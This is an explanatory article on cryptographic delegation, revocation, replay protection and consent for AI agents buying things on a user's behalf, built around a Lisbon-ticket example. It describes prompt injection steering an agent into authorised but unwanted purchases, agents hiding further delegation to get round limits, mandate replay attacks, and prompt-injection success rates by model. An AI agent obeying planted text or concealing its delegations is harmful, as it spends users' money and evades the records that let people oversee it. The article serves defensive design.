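- The *delegation token*, which Ana signs, contains references to the other two, such as their hashes. It also contains an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it.

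The airline checks that Ana's ID token is valid, that the Agent-ID token was properly issued, and that the delegation token refers to both. This prevents anyone from combining Ana's permission with another agent's identity. The delegation token can also contain an address for recording the agent's actions and a summary of the agent's goal, which the airline could use to direct the agent to the right page.

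South and colleagues give an example of why an agent's limitations matter. An agent that can read only text logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as a physician. The agent misses a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks the standard warning in its report. With a record that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

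The hashes in this scheme link the delegation to the two identities but not to an order. The three tokens would be the same whether the agent was buying the $560 ticket or the $640 one, so the airline would also need a signed order that contains the hash of the delegation token.

An ID token records one login and normally expires soon afterwards, so the airline has to decide whether a reference to Ana's expired token can support a delegation that runs until Friday.

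### UCAN and zCap invocations

UCAN builds a reference to the delegation into each action. Its specification uses a car to explain the difference between a *delegation* and an *invocation*. Akiko gives Boris her car keys before she goes away for the weekend, which is a delegation. She may find him rude if he immediately leaves the café to go for a drive. If she also asks him to run errands, that request is an invocation, and she expects him to set off.

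A UCAN chain starts with whoever controls the resource. The airline would first sign a delegation that gives Ana authority over her own account, and Ana would sign one for the travel agent. The agent's invocation might then look like this, without the signature:

```
{
  "iss": "travel agent's key",
  "sub": "airline's key",
  "cmd": "/ticket/buy",
  "args": {
    "passenger": "ana", "destination": "LIS",
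    "refundable": true, "price": 560
  },
  "prf": [
    "hash of the airline's delegation to Ana",
    "hash of Ana's delegation to the travel agent"
  ],
  "nonce": "4d616e7920",
  "exp": 1791201300
}
```

"cmd" is the command, "args" contains its arguments, and "prf" lists the proofs in order, starting from the airline. The agent signs the whole invocation, so it doesn't need a separate hash of the body. The airline must check the arguments against the policy in every delegation on the list and reject the invocation if any policy fails. The specification recommends an expiry time of a few minutes, which limits how long a thief could use an intercepted invocation.

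Two otherwise identical orders count as separate tasks if they have different nonces. If the travel company runs two copies of the agent to see which finishes first, the specification recommends that both use the same nonce, so the airline can recognise identical orders as one task. This helps only if both copies pick the same flight at the same price.

These details come from release candidate 1.0.0-rc.1, and they differ from Prakash's description. Prakash writes that UCAN puts each delegation inside the next one, so that tokens grow quadratically with the length of the chain, and that its permissions are plain strings that can't express conditions. In the current format, the invocation contains one hash per delegation, and the UCAN delegation specification defines a policy language for restricting the arguments. Prakash also objects that UCAN's identifiers make it depend on blockchains,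 but the specification's examples use identifiers that are just public keys. Prakash's criticism may have been fair for older versions.

A zCap invocation serves the same purpose but includes the full chain, so the airline can check it without fetching any delegations, though it may have to look up some keys. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, agents can extend either kind of chain without contacting a server. Their comparison reached its first release candidate on 17 November 2026 and was still awaiting approval by the foundation's steering committee.

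### Mandates and exact-transaction approval

With D, Ana approves a range of possible purchases and lets the agent choose one. She could instead wait until the agent has found a flight and then sign the exact order.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, supports both and calls the signed records *mandates*. If Ana is present, she signs a cart mandate for the specific ticket and price. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate containing her conditions in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. The intent mandate serves much the same purpose as D. A cart mandate gives the agent less freedom and the airline better evidence, but Ana has to be available to sign it.

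The card networks have their own proposals. Prakash describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a cryptographic audit trail for transactions that agents start. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. A shop can't tell from Web Bot Auth alone what a particular customer has allowed.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the approval of a payment to a hash of its payer, payee, amount, currency, fees and other details. Without this, two managers might approve a payment on screen, and the file their company later sends to the bank might have different details. If any of the hashed details changes, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. An agent can pay without asking within limits a person has set, but a new payee or a higher amount requires a person to approve the exact hash. The paper describes the architecture of a system sold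 by ChainIT, where the authors are executives.

### Delegation receipts

Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol is mainly about whether Ana can trust the travel company. She types her request, but the company writes the agent's instructions and could change them afterwards. In a dispute, the company's own logs may be the only record of what she authorised.

The protocol would work like this for Ana:

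1. The travel company shows her its instructions to the agent, along with the permitted actions, the prohibitions and the time limit.
2. She signs a *receipt* that contains all of these, with a hash of the instructions.
3. The company submits the receipt to an append-only log, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before, so that nobody can quietly change or delete an old entry.
4. The log returns a timestamp and a proof that it has recorded the receipt. The agent may not begin before then.
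5. Before each action, the agent runs up to 15 checks. It confirms, for example, that Ana hasn't withdrawn the receipt, that her signature is valid, that the receipt permits the action, and that the company's instructions still have the same hash.
6. The agent signs a log entry containing the receipt's hash, the type of action, a hash of the content, the destination and the time.

The last step creates a reference for each action, but it goes in a log, not in the request to the airline. The draft has the agent do the checks, so the airline doesn't have to change anything, but the travel company runs the agent's software and could make it skip them. An airline that wanted its own assurance could ask for the signed log entry and the receipt before selling the ticket.

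Nelson also claims that anyone can prove from the public log that a company departed from its instructions. The receipt establishes what Ana approved, but to find a difference, someone also needs the instructions the agent actually received, which the travel company has.

The $600 limit doesn't fit easily into the receipt's basic format, which defines a permitted action only by an operation and a resource, such as "buy" and "ticket". Nelson allows extra information in a "metadata" field, but software must ignore any metadata it doesn't recognise, so a limit placed there could be ignored, just like an extra claim in a JWT.

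The draft's replay check is also inconsistent. As explained in the text, it blocks a receipt only while another check of it is in progress. But the pseudocode blocks any second use of a receipt within a session, which would prevent an agent from searching for a flight and then buying it under one receipt.

Permissions are hard to write in advance, so an optional step has the agent first attempt the task in a sandbox, a test environment with no access to real accounts, while the software records everything it tries to reach. Ana then reviews a plain-language list of what was recorded and signs only what she accepts. This bases the permissions on what the agent does rather than a guess about what it would need, but the agent may approach the task differently once it sees real flights and prices.

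Version 10 of Nelson's draft is dated 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December. Nelson told an IETF mailing list in *Individual Submission* that the draft is an individual submission. Its intended status is informational, so it isn't on course to become a standard.

### What the AIP tests measured

AIP has published measurements of speed and security. Prakash calls its tokens "Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens". A token for Ana's purchase might contain these blocks:

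```
Block 0   Ana's system     tools: search, buy    budget: 60000 cents
                           at most 3 delegations, 30 minutes
Block 1   travel agent     to: payment agent     tools: buy
                           budget: 58000 cents   reason: "Lisbon ticket"
Block 2   payment agent    completed             cost: 56000 cents
                           hash of the result
```

Every agent that passes on authority has to give a reason. An optional final block records the outcome. The agent that did the work signs this block, so a dishonest agent can report a false result under its own name. But the agent that delegated the task or an outside auditor can add a signature after checking the result. For a single agent, AIP has a simpler form, a 356-byte JWT.

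Despite the name "invocation-bound", the agent sends the same token with every call, and the paper describes no signature over the individual request. The airline can tell from the token whose permission to apply, but the token doesn't tie that permission to the $560 order. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop someone from replaying it before it expires, and relies on encrypted connections and nonces for that. The budget is also only a ceiling for each token, and the verifier doesn't add up what agents have spent.

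To measure the delay, Prakash made 100 MCP tool calls under each of three conditions on one computer. The calls averaged 0.301 milliseconds without authentication and 0.523 milliseconds with the simpler token, an increase of 0.22 milliseconds. The chained token added slightly less, 0.18 milliseconds.

In another test, one agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated a task to another. The whole process took 2,749 milliseconds on average, of which AIP took 2.35, or 0.086%. The test had only ten runs, but the language models took so much longer than the cryptography that more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

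The messages in the tool-call test never left the computer, although the paper calls the test a "real MCP deployment". The paper compares AIP with using no authentication, and Prakash lists a comparison with OAuth as future work. The results show that checking the signatures is fast, but they don't include the time to fetch an unfamiliar company's keys over the internet, which could easily be longer.

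The security test consisted of six attacks, each repeated 100 times:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool that the delegation doesn't allow | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate more times than the limit allows | Rejected | Accepted |
| Present an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
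| Alter the token | Rejected | Rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks. But repeating an attack against the same software adds little information, so this is closer to six results than to 600. Prakash designed both the protocol and the tests, and the tests didn't include replaying an unexpired token, which the paper lists as an unsolved threat.

Only AIP stopped two of the attacks, and both break rules that AIP introduced. An ordinary JWT has no limit on delegation and no field for stating a reason, so there is nothing to enforce. The rule about reasons only forbids an empty field, so an agent could satisfy it by writing "x".

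Delegation limits are disputed. Zagidulin and Caballero consider it a mistake to forbid agents from delegating further, because an agent can get around the ban by sharing its key or forwarding another agent's requests. The airline's records would then show only the agent that was allowed to act. AIP normally permits a few delegations, but an agent that has reached the limit has the same reason to hide the next one.

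### When the travel company holds the key

If only Ana can sign the delegation D, her signature shows what she permitted, even if a travel company holds the agent's key and can sign orders itself. An employee could use that key to order a ticket within her limits, but couldn't raise the $600 limit or extend the deadline. Requiring signatures from both Ana and the agent therefore protects her better than requiring only the agent's.

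The protection disappears if the company also holds Ana's key, perhaps to spare her from managing it. Nelson recommends keeping the user's key in protected hardware, and lets her sign through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. However, the travel company still displays the text she approves, so it could show her a $600 limit and have her sign a statement that allows $6,000. To prevent this, a program that the company doesn't control would have to read the limits from D and show them to her.

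Zagidulin and Caballero also want to keep the agent's key outside the agent, in a more predictable component that signs on the agent's behalf, like a credential wallet. That component could also compare each order with D before signing, which would stop a misled agent from ordering the $640 ticket even if the airline checked nothing. But if the component runs on the travel company's servers, the company can still make it sign.

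### What the signatures reveal

Signed delegations also create a record of who deals with whom. If the travel agent uses the same key everywhere, an airline and a hotel could compare their records and work out which customers they share. The airline can use this evidence to prove Ana's order in court, but an employee could also leak it to a newspaper as proof of the order.

Zagidulin and Caballero found that none of the designs they surveyed hides the parties in a chain from the service. With UCAN and zCaps, both the service and the agent making the request can read the whole chain. OAuth agents see only their own tokens, but the authorization server can record every delegation it handles, and so can learn about Ana's dealings.

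They suggest using a new key for each delegation. The airline could still verify every signature, but it couldn't match the keys it sees with those the hotel sees. An auditor could later use separate records to find out who was behind the keys. This protects the travel agent and any agents it uses better than it protects Ana, whose name has to be on the ticket. New keys also make it harder for the airline to block one faulty agent, unless the travel company identifies that agent in some other way.

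A public log can also reveal private information. In Nelson's protocol, each log entry includes a hash of the submitter's public key. If Ana submits her own receipts with the same key each time, anyone who knows that key can see when and how often she delegates, but not what she delegates.

### Services that don't check

A reference protects Ana at the time of purchase only if the airline checks it. An airline that ignores h will still sell the $640 ticket. AIP's threat model likewise assumes that the verifier is honest and correctly written.

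There is little evidence that any of the designs is widely used. Prakash hadn't deployed AIP in a production system with real users when the paper appeared in March 2026. The UCAN specification mentions one production system, built by the company Storacha, that uses UCAN to request actions from services.

D and the signed orders would not have stopped the sale, since the airline never looked at them. But if the travel company keeps them, Ana can use them in a dispute to show that the order exceeded her limits, which gives her a claim against the travel company.

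An airline could also start requiring signed references before the rest of the industry does. It could accept ordinary tokens when agents search for flights and require a signed reference only when they buy. Most of its traffic would stay the same, but Ana would need a key that the airline recognises, and her agent would have to support the airline's format.

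## Expiry, revocation and renewed consent

On Tuesday Ana cancels her trip to Lisbon and withdraws her permission, but her payment agent is offline. On Wednesday the agent reconnects, still holding the signed chain that runs from Ana through the travel agent, and orders the $560 ticket. Every signature is genuine, neither statement has expired, and the order is within every limit. If the airline checks only what the agent sends, it will sell the ticket.

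The chain proves that Ana gave permission on Monday, but the airline also needs to know whether that permission still holds on Wednesday, which nothing she signed on Monday can show. Blackburn and colleagues build their Provable Authority protocol around this difference. The record of a grant never changes, a withdrawal adds a new entry, and the service checks whether the grant is still in force each time it relies on it. The old record remains useful because it can show that a purchase at noon on Tuesday was authorised.

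### How long a stolen token works

The simplest way to end an agent's authority is to let it expire. Suppose the airline issues tokens that last an hour, and a thief copies one at a random moment. On average half of its life is left, so the thief has 30 minutes. If the token lasts L seconds and the thief makes v calls a second:

```
average number of calls = v × L / 2
largest number of calls = v × L
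```

| Token lifetime | Average time left | Calls at 1 a second | Calls at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 150 | 15,000 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 | 3,000 |

The same averages apply to a cancellation at a random moment if the airline relies on expiry alone. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that login systems are designed for a human pace of about one request a second. At that pace, a one-minute delay in cutting off access allows about 60 unwanted requests, compared with 6,000 for an agent making 100 requests a second.

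The number of calls matters most when each call adds a little more harm, as when the Drift attacker exported customer records. A thief who wants a plane ticket needs only one call, so a price limit protects Ana better than a shorter lifetime. Short lifetimes also don't help against an attacker who stays on the agent's computer and copies each new token as it arrives.

Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used instead of how long it lasts. After 50 calls, for example, the agent has to return to the authorization server, which refuses to renew the credential if someone has revoked the agent's authority. In a simulation at 100 calls a second, a revoked agent made 6,000 more calls with a one-minute token and 50 with the use limit. These figures follow directly from the rates and limits Parakhin chose, so they illustrate the formula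 but don't test it. The limit applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 50 calls each could still make 500. Someone other than the token's holder has to count the calls, because a thief who holds the token won't count them.

### Checking whether a permission still stands

*Token introspection*, which the IETF standardised in 2015 as RFC 7662, lets the airline check a token by sending it to the authorization server. The server reports whether the token is active and can add details such as its scope. If Ana has told the server about the cancellation, the airline finds out before it sells the ticket.

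Each check takes time and reveals to the server where Ana's agent is shopping. Services often reuse a recent answer to save time, but an answer the airline keeps for five minutes can be five minutes out of date. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay from checking is acceptable in most cases because network access is widely available. They note that it grows with the depth of the chain if each level's status must be checked separately.

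The authorization server can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for a query. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines messages companies can use to notify each other of events such as a revoked session. Global Token Revocation, an individual Internet-Draft, describes a request for an authorization server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The draft was at version 06 when *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cited it in October.

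Pushed messages work only if the sender has a record of which services to notify. Ana's server may have no record of the airline, because the payment agent chose it after Ana went offline. If the message gets lost, the airline has no sign that anything is wrong.

| Method | When the airline learns that Ana cancelled | If the connection to her server fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | Never, but the permission eventually runs out | Nothing changes |
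| Introspection | At the next order, unless it reuses an old answer | It must refuse the order or take a risk |
| Pushed message | When the message arrives | It keeps accepting the old permission |

No signature scheme avoids this choice. An airline that verifies an order without contacting anyone can't learn about something that happened after its last update. It can only decide how old its information may be. Blackburn and colleagues write the rule like this:

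```
current time − time of status report ≤ the smaller of two limits:
    the limit for this level of risk
    the limit in the organisation's own policy
```

One proposal lets a service rely on a stored, signed status report for a small, reversible payment to a familiar payee. A new payee or an irreversible payment requires a live check. Under the proposal, the service also records which report it used and how old it was, so that "verified offline" has a definite meaning in a later dispute.

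As a compromise, the payment agent could fetch a signed confirmation from Ana's server that her permission still stands, valid for ten minutes, and attach it to the order. The airline could check it with the server's public key without contacting anyone. When the payment agent reconnected on Wednesday, the server would not issue one. But a cancellation might still not take effect for ten minutes, and the agent couldn't buy anything while Ana's server was down.

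### Revocation along a chain

If the airline checks the status of every statement in a chain, Ana can cut off all the later agents by withdrawing hers. But it is difficult for the airline to find out about the withdrawal. An agent can narrow a macaroon or a Biscuit token and pass it on without telling anybody, so the issuer may not know who holds a copy. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation as calling revocation for such chains "largely unsolved".

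A token issued through Token Exchange normally remains valid when somebody revokes the original. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that a job may no longer need the token that started it. Suppose the payment agent asked the airline on Monday to buy the ticket as soon as the fare fell below $600. The airline checked the token when it accepted that instruction and may not check again when the fare drops. To stop the purchase, somebody has to cancel the waiting order as well as revoke the token. The paper therefore treats a revocation as unfinished until the system has accounted for every derived token and accepted operation, with anything it can't account for marked as open or unknown.

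Chains can also join. Suppose Ana uses a hotel agent too, and both of her agents let the payment agent charge her card for the holiday:

```
Ana -> travel agent -> payment agent
Ana -> hotel agent  -> payment agent
```

If the travel agent withdraws its permission, the payment agent should still be able to pay for the hotel. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. They treat the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow, or *edge*, between two of them. To revoke an edge e from a graph G, the system works out this set:

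```
agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here "reach" means every agent that has at least one unbroken path of valid delegations from the starting point, in this case Ana. The system lists those agents, deletes the edge, and lists them again. Only the agents missing from the second list lose their authority. The payment agent stays on the list because it still has a path through the hotel agent.

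The rule assumes that any one path is enough, so it would be wrong if Ana required both agents to approve each payment. It is also unsuitable if someone has stolen the payment agent's key, because Ana would then want to block that agent entirely. The graph must also cover one permission at a time. If the hotel agent allowed payments only for rooms, its path must not preserve the permission to buy plane tickets.

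When Ana cancels the whole holiday, she withdraws both of her own delegations. A system that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find another path to the payment agent both times and leave it authorised. It has to remove both delegations from the graph before it checks which agents have lost their authority. In tests on random graphs, handling simultaneous withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

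Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, software for building systems of several agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent was shared, meaning that it received authority from more than one other agent. The researchers replayed 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another path of authority. VERA kept the agent authorised every time, while the common method of revoking everything further down the chain removed its authority every time. VERA's perfect score follows from how they defined the right answer. The finding that about half of the combinations had shared agents is more informative, although the researchers designed these workflows and real ones may differ.

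For a graph of 2,000 agents, working out which ones lose authority took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took 464 milliseconds. A service does this only when it learns of a revocation, not on every request, so the overhead is modest. However, VERA doesn't notify services of revocations. If nobody has told the airline that Ana cancelled, the airline will apply the rule correctly but to an outdated graph.

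### Why a signature can't enforce single use

An order that passes a signature check at 11:50 will pass the same check at 11:51, because neither the message nor the key has changed. To sell Ana one ticket and not two, the airline has to remember what it has already done. It needs to store:

- the nonces of recent orders, for as long as it would accept their timestamps
- whether an agent has used Ana's delegation, until the delegation expires
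- how much of her budget agents have spent or reserved
- any withdrawals it has heard about, until the withdrawn statements would have expired anyway

It also has to check and update this record in one indivisible step. Otherwise two of its servers could receive copies of the same order, both find the delegation unused, and both sell a ticket.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), reports that signed mandates in the original version of Google's payment protocol AP2 could be used more than once. The protocol required signatures and expiry times but did not require the party checking a mandate to reject one that had already been used. An attacker could cause a double payment by copying a mandate from a debugging log and presenting it again, and an honest agent could cause one by retrying after a delay.

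They propose a program that sits in front of the merchant and checks each mandate in this order:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects a mandate that is too old.
2. It computes a hash of details such as the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope, and compares it with the hash in the mandate. This stops someone from using the mandate at a different merchant.
3. It looks for the mandate's nonce in a shared record and, in the same step, adds it if it isn't there. If the nonce was already there, the program rejects the mandate.

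In the simulation, the new program stopped every attack, while a checker that looked only at signatures and expiry stopped none. Both of the program's added checks were needed, because recording nonces stopped repeated use at the same merchant and comparing the hashes stopped use elsewhere. These results were nearly inevitable, since the simpler checker couldn't detect either kind of misuse. They show that the program works as designed, but they don't measure how often such attacks happen.

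The speed measurements are more useful. At 10,000 requests a second, each check took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, mostly for the signature. Lan and colleagues also report that the record of nonces levelled off at about 12 MB, but the test lasted only ten seconds, so it couldn't show how much a longer storage period would need. Keeping nonces for a minute at the same rate would take roughly 72 MB, which is still small. A more serious flaw is that their published procedure doesn't reject mandates dated in the future, so the program could delete such a mandate's nonce while the mandate would still be accepted.

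AP2 has since added defences against replay in version 0.2, from April 2026, according to Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Mandate*. This version distinguishes open mandates, which contain the user's conditions, from closed ones, which authorise an exact purchase. In their analysis, a closed mandate can be used only once, while an open one can support several purchases if its conditions allow that and the total stays within the limit. They still rate replay as a medium risk, and slightly higher when several agents can present the same mandate at once. They built their own deployment to test because they found no complete public one.

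Other payment systems also need to record which payments have already been used. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes a server that delivers a paid service several times for one payment because it doesn't record the payment before delivering.

### Retries and reservations

Refusing every repeated request can lead to a duplicate purchase when a reply gets lost. Suppose the airline sells the ticket but its confirmation never reaches the payment agent. The agent sends the order again, and the airline refuses because it has seen the nonce. The agent may conclude that the purchase failed and buy from another airline. It would be better for the airline to recognise the repeated order and return the original confirmation. *APEX* (2026), a design for agent payments, similarly honours a retry that carries the same identifier and rejects a conflicting duplicate. Blackburn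 and colleagues treat a lost reply as an unknown outcome, which the system must look up before it resubmits anything.

To stop two payment agents from each spending the same $600, both airlines' requests have to pass through a shared record. Provable Authority keeps one and reserves money in it before allowing a payment:

1. The system checks the proposed payment against the current permission and limits.
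2. It sets the amount aside in a shared ledger, which handles competing requests one at a time.
3. If the payment needs a person's approval, the system obtains it and then checks the permission again, in case something has changed.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The payment system checks the credential, marks it as used, and submits the payment.

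In the paper's example, two requests for $4,000 arrive together when $5,000 is left in the monthly budget, and the ledger accepts only one. In Ana's case, reserving $590 for a purchase at one airline would leave $10, so the second agent couldn't spend $580 elsewhere. If the first sale wasn't completed, the ledger would make the $590 available again.

Blackburn and colleagues report no measurements of the system's speed or reliability. The method requires everyone to use the same ledger, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between rival airlines. For card purchases, the bank that issued Ana's card is a natural place to keep the ledger, because both charges pass through it. The bank could enforce a $600 total without either airline learning about the other's sale, though it couldn't easily tell whether a ticket was refundable.

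### Tasks that continue while the user is away

An agent can use short-lived access tokens for a long task if it also has a refresh token. Ana could approve the task once on Monday, and the airline's authorization server could then issue access tokens that last five minutes and a refresh token that works until Friday. Every five minutes, the agent would use the refresh token to get a new access token, and the server would check whether Ana had revoked her approval. If she had, the agent would lose access within five minutes of her revocation, even if the booking system never checked for revocation itself.

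The refresh token is then more valuable to steal. For applications that can't store a secret securely, OAuth 2.1 requires the server either to tie refresh tokens to a key or to replace them after each use. If the server replaces them and an old one is used again, this shows that two parties have had the same token, and the server can cancel the authorization.

A refresh token renews the permission that Ana already gave. If the only suitable flight costs $640, the agent needs a new decision from her, and she may not be at her computer. *CIBA* (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID standard, lets her decide on another device:

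1. The agent's software asks the authorization server for approval and identifies Ana. It can include a short message for her to see.
2. The server sends a prompt to her phone and gives the software an identifier for the request.
3. Ana logs in on her phone and approves or refuses.
4. The software uses the identifier to collect a token if she approved.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with the pace of autonomous agents. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it must be right for an agent that needs hundreds of decisions an hour, though Ana's purchase needs only one. In Provable Authority, approving a $640 ticket wouldn't raise Ana's $600 limit for the next ticket.

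### Consent fatigue

CIBA lets the agent start the request, so a misled or badly designed agent can keep sending prompts to Ana's phone. NIST compares this with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has a password sends login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. Even without an attacker, a user can start approving an agent's prompts by reflex, because clicking "allow" is the quickest way to finish the task.

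There is limited evidence of how people respond to permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (some reports had both problems). Because the study only included reports of things going wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

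A habit of approving prompts also reveals little about what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An AI travel agent that saw Ana approve ten hotel searches shouldn't conclude that she would approve an eleventh, let alone a purchase.

One remedy is to let users set a boundary, such as allowing email only to addresses at their own company, and ask them again only when the agent goes outside it. *Options, Not Clicks* tested such a system and found that participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. Another remedy, described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is to have the user approve a whole plan. Ana can do this sensibly only if the plan shows the price and fare terms.

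*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones. It tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effect of an action. On 97 harmless test tasks, these designs averaged 0.75 prompts per task, and the agent finished every task. Because the approvers were simulated and the paper's model of fatigue rests on assumptions, the results can't show how carefully a tired person would read the prompts.

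The travel agent would need Ana's consent again to change her limits or to continue after Friday. It can search, compare fares and renew its short-lived tokens without interrupting her. If she doesn't answer the request to continue, her permission should expire. She might miss a cheap fare, but she won't have to pay for a trip she forgot she requested.

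## What a valid proof of authority leaves open

Suppose the delegation statement that Ana signed doesn't name a passenger, and a hotel page misleads her travel agent into ordering a $590 refundable ticket to Lisbon for a stranger. The airline goes through its checks:

| What the airline checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Ana's signature on the delegation statement | Valid |
| The agent's signature on the order, made with the key that Ana named | Valid |
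| The hashes, the time and the nonce | Correct |
| Whether Ana has withdrawn the permission, or an agent has already used it | Neither |
| One refundable ticket to Lisbon, at most $600, by Friday | Within the limits |
| The passenger | No limit to check |

The airline follows its procedure correctly and sells the ticket. If the statement had also named Ana as the passenger, the airline would not have sold it.

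Better limits would not stop every attack of this kind. Suppose the statement does name Ana as the passenger, and several airlines accept it. The agent finds a suitable refundable ticket for $480. It then reads a false claim on a page that this airline has cancelled its Lisbon flights for the week. The page's author earns a commission on a rival airline's sales. The agent relies on the claim and buys the rival's $590 ticket.

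If the claim had been true, the $590 ticket would have been the right choice, and the agent would have sent the same order. Any limit on orders that blocks the bad purchase would therefore also block the good one. Ana could permit only one flight, but then she would have to choose it herself. A rule such as "buy the cheapest" wouldn't help either, because somebody would still have to find out which flights were available, and the agent got that wrong.

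### Reach and use

Cases like this support an argument that authentication can't secure agents, because permissions govern what an agent can reach and not how it uses that reach:

1. A service can check only whether an order falls within the agent's permissions.
2. A useful agent has to be free to choose among several permitted orders.
3. Strangers can influence the choice through the text the agent reads.
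4. Some of the permitted choices harm the principal.
5. So an order can pass every check and still be the one an attacker wanted.

The reply, which South and colleagues make in part, is that a tricked agent can still do only what its permissions allow, and that a signed record shows whose agent did it. People who give this reply can accept all five steps but deny the further conclusion that authentication is useless. They think tight limits can keep the harm in step 4 small and good records can help the victim recover the loss.

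The critic disputes both points. Limits tight enough to make every permitted choice harmless may leave the agent with nothing useful to decide. The record also identifies Ana's agent but not the person who planted the false claim.

I think the reply is convincing for financial losses but weak for leaks of private information. In the second attack Ana overpays by only $110, and she can get a refund if she notices in time. But if she lets an agent read her email and write to hotels, a misled agent could tell a hotel about her medical treatment without exceeding either permission, and she couldn't undo the disclosure.

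### How often agents are misled

The third step depends on how well models resist prompt injection, and their resistance has improved a good deal. Schneier (2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

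The security firm Gray Swan, which built that test, has since launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newest models did best, with Anthropic's close behind, and that models with published weights were generally more vulnerable. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for Moonshot's Kimi.

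| Model | Successful attacks | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic's results |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% within 15 attempts | Anthropic's results |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic's results |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
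| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan's tracker |

These rates depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced rates of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in material an agent processes. Ana's agent faces the second kind. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that Anthropic had tested injection in four settings, OpenAI and Meta in one each, and Google in none.

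The software around the model also affects how often prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic reports that in its earlier browser tests, where the attacker adapted to the defences, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

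A low rate and a tight limit work well together, because the expected loss from an attempt is at most the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the most the agent can spend:

```
0.2% × $600   = $1.20
0.2% × $3,000 = $6.00
```

But an attacker doesn't need to target Ana specifically. If 100,000 agents each read the planted page once and the 0.2% rate held, the page would mislead about 200 of them, and all 200 could send orders with valid signatures.

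### Adding intent to the delegation

A valid order can still be unwanted, so some designers want to check what the user meant as well as what she permitted. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes doing this at every step of a delegation chain. The system is designed for US federal agencies, where one agency's intake agent might pass part of a benefits claim to a contractor's records agent.

A central program called the Delegation Authority Service issues every token, and agents can't write their own. If the travel agent delegated Ana's purchase to a payment agent, the token might contain:

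```
id          identifier of this token
from, to    travel agent, payment agent
scope       buy tickets
calls       API calls that the scope allows
intent      "Buy Ana a refundable ticket to Lisbon"
policies    rules that every later token must keep
parent      hash of the previous token
expires     Friday
signature   made by the Delegation Authority Service
```

The intent field also contains a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. As in other chains, the scope can only become narrower. The service adds three checks at different times:

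1. *Before delegation*, it compares the original goal with the travel agent's description of the subtask. A filter rejects descriptions with words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the description contradicts the goal. If it finds a contradiction, the service still overrules it when the description contains an ordinary work term, such as "verify", and no forbidden word.
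2. *During the task*, a proxy (a program between the agent and the outside systems) blocks any API call that isn't on the token's list.
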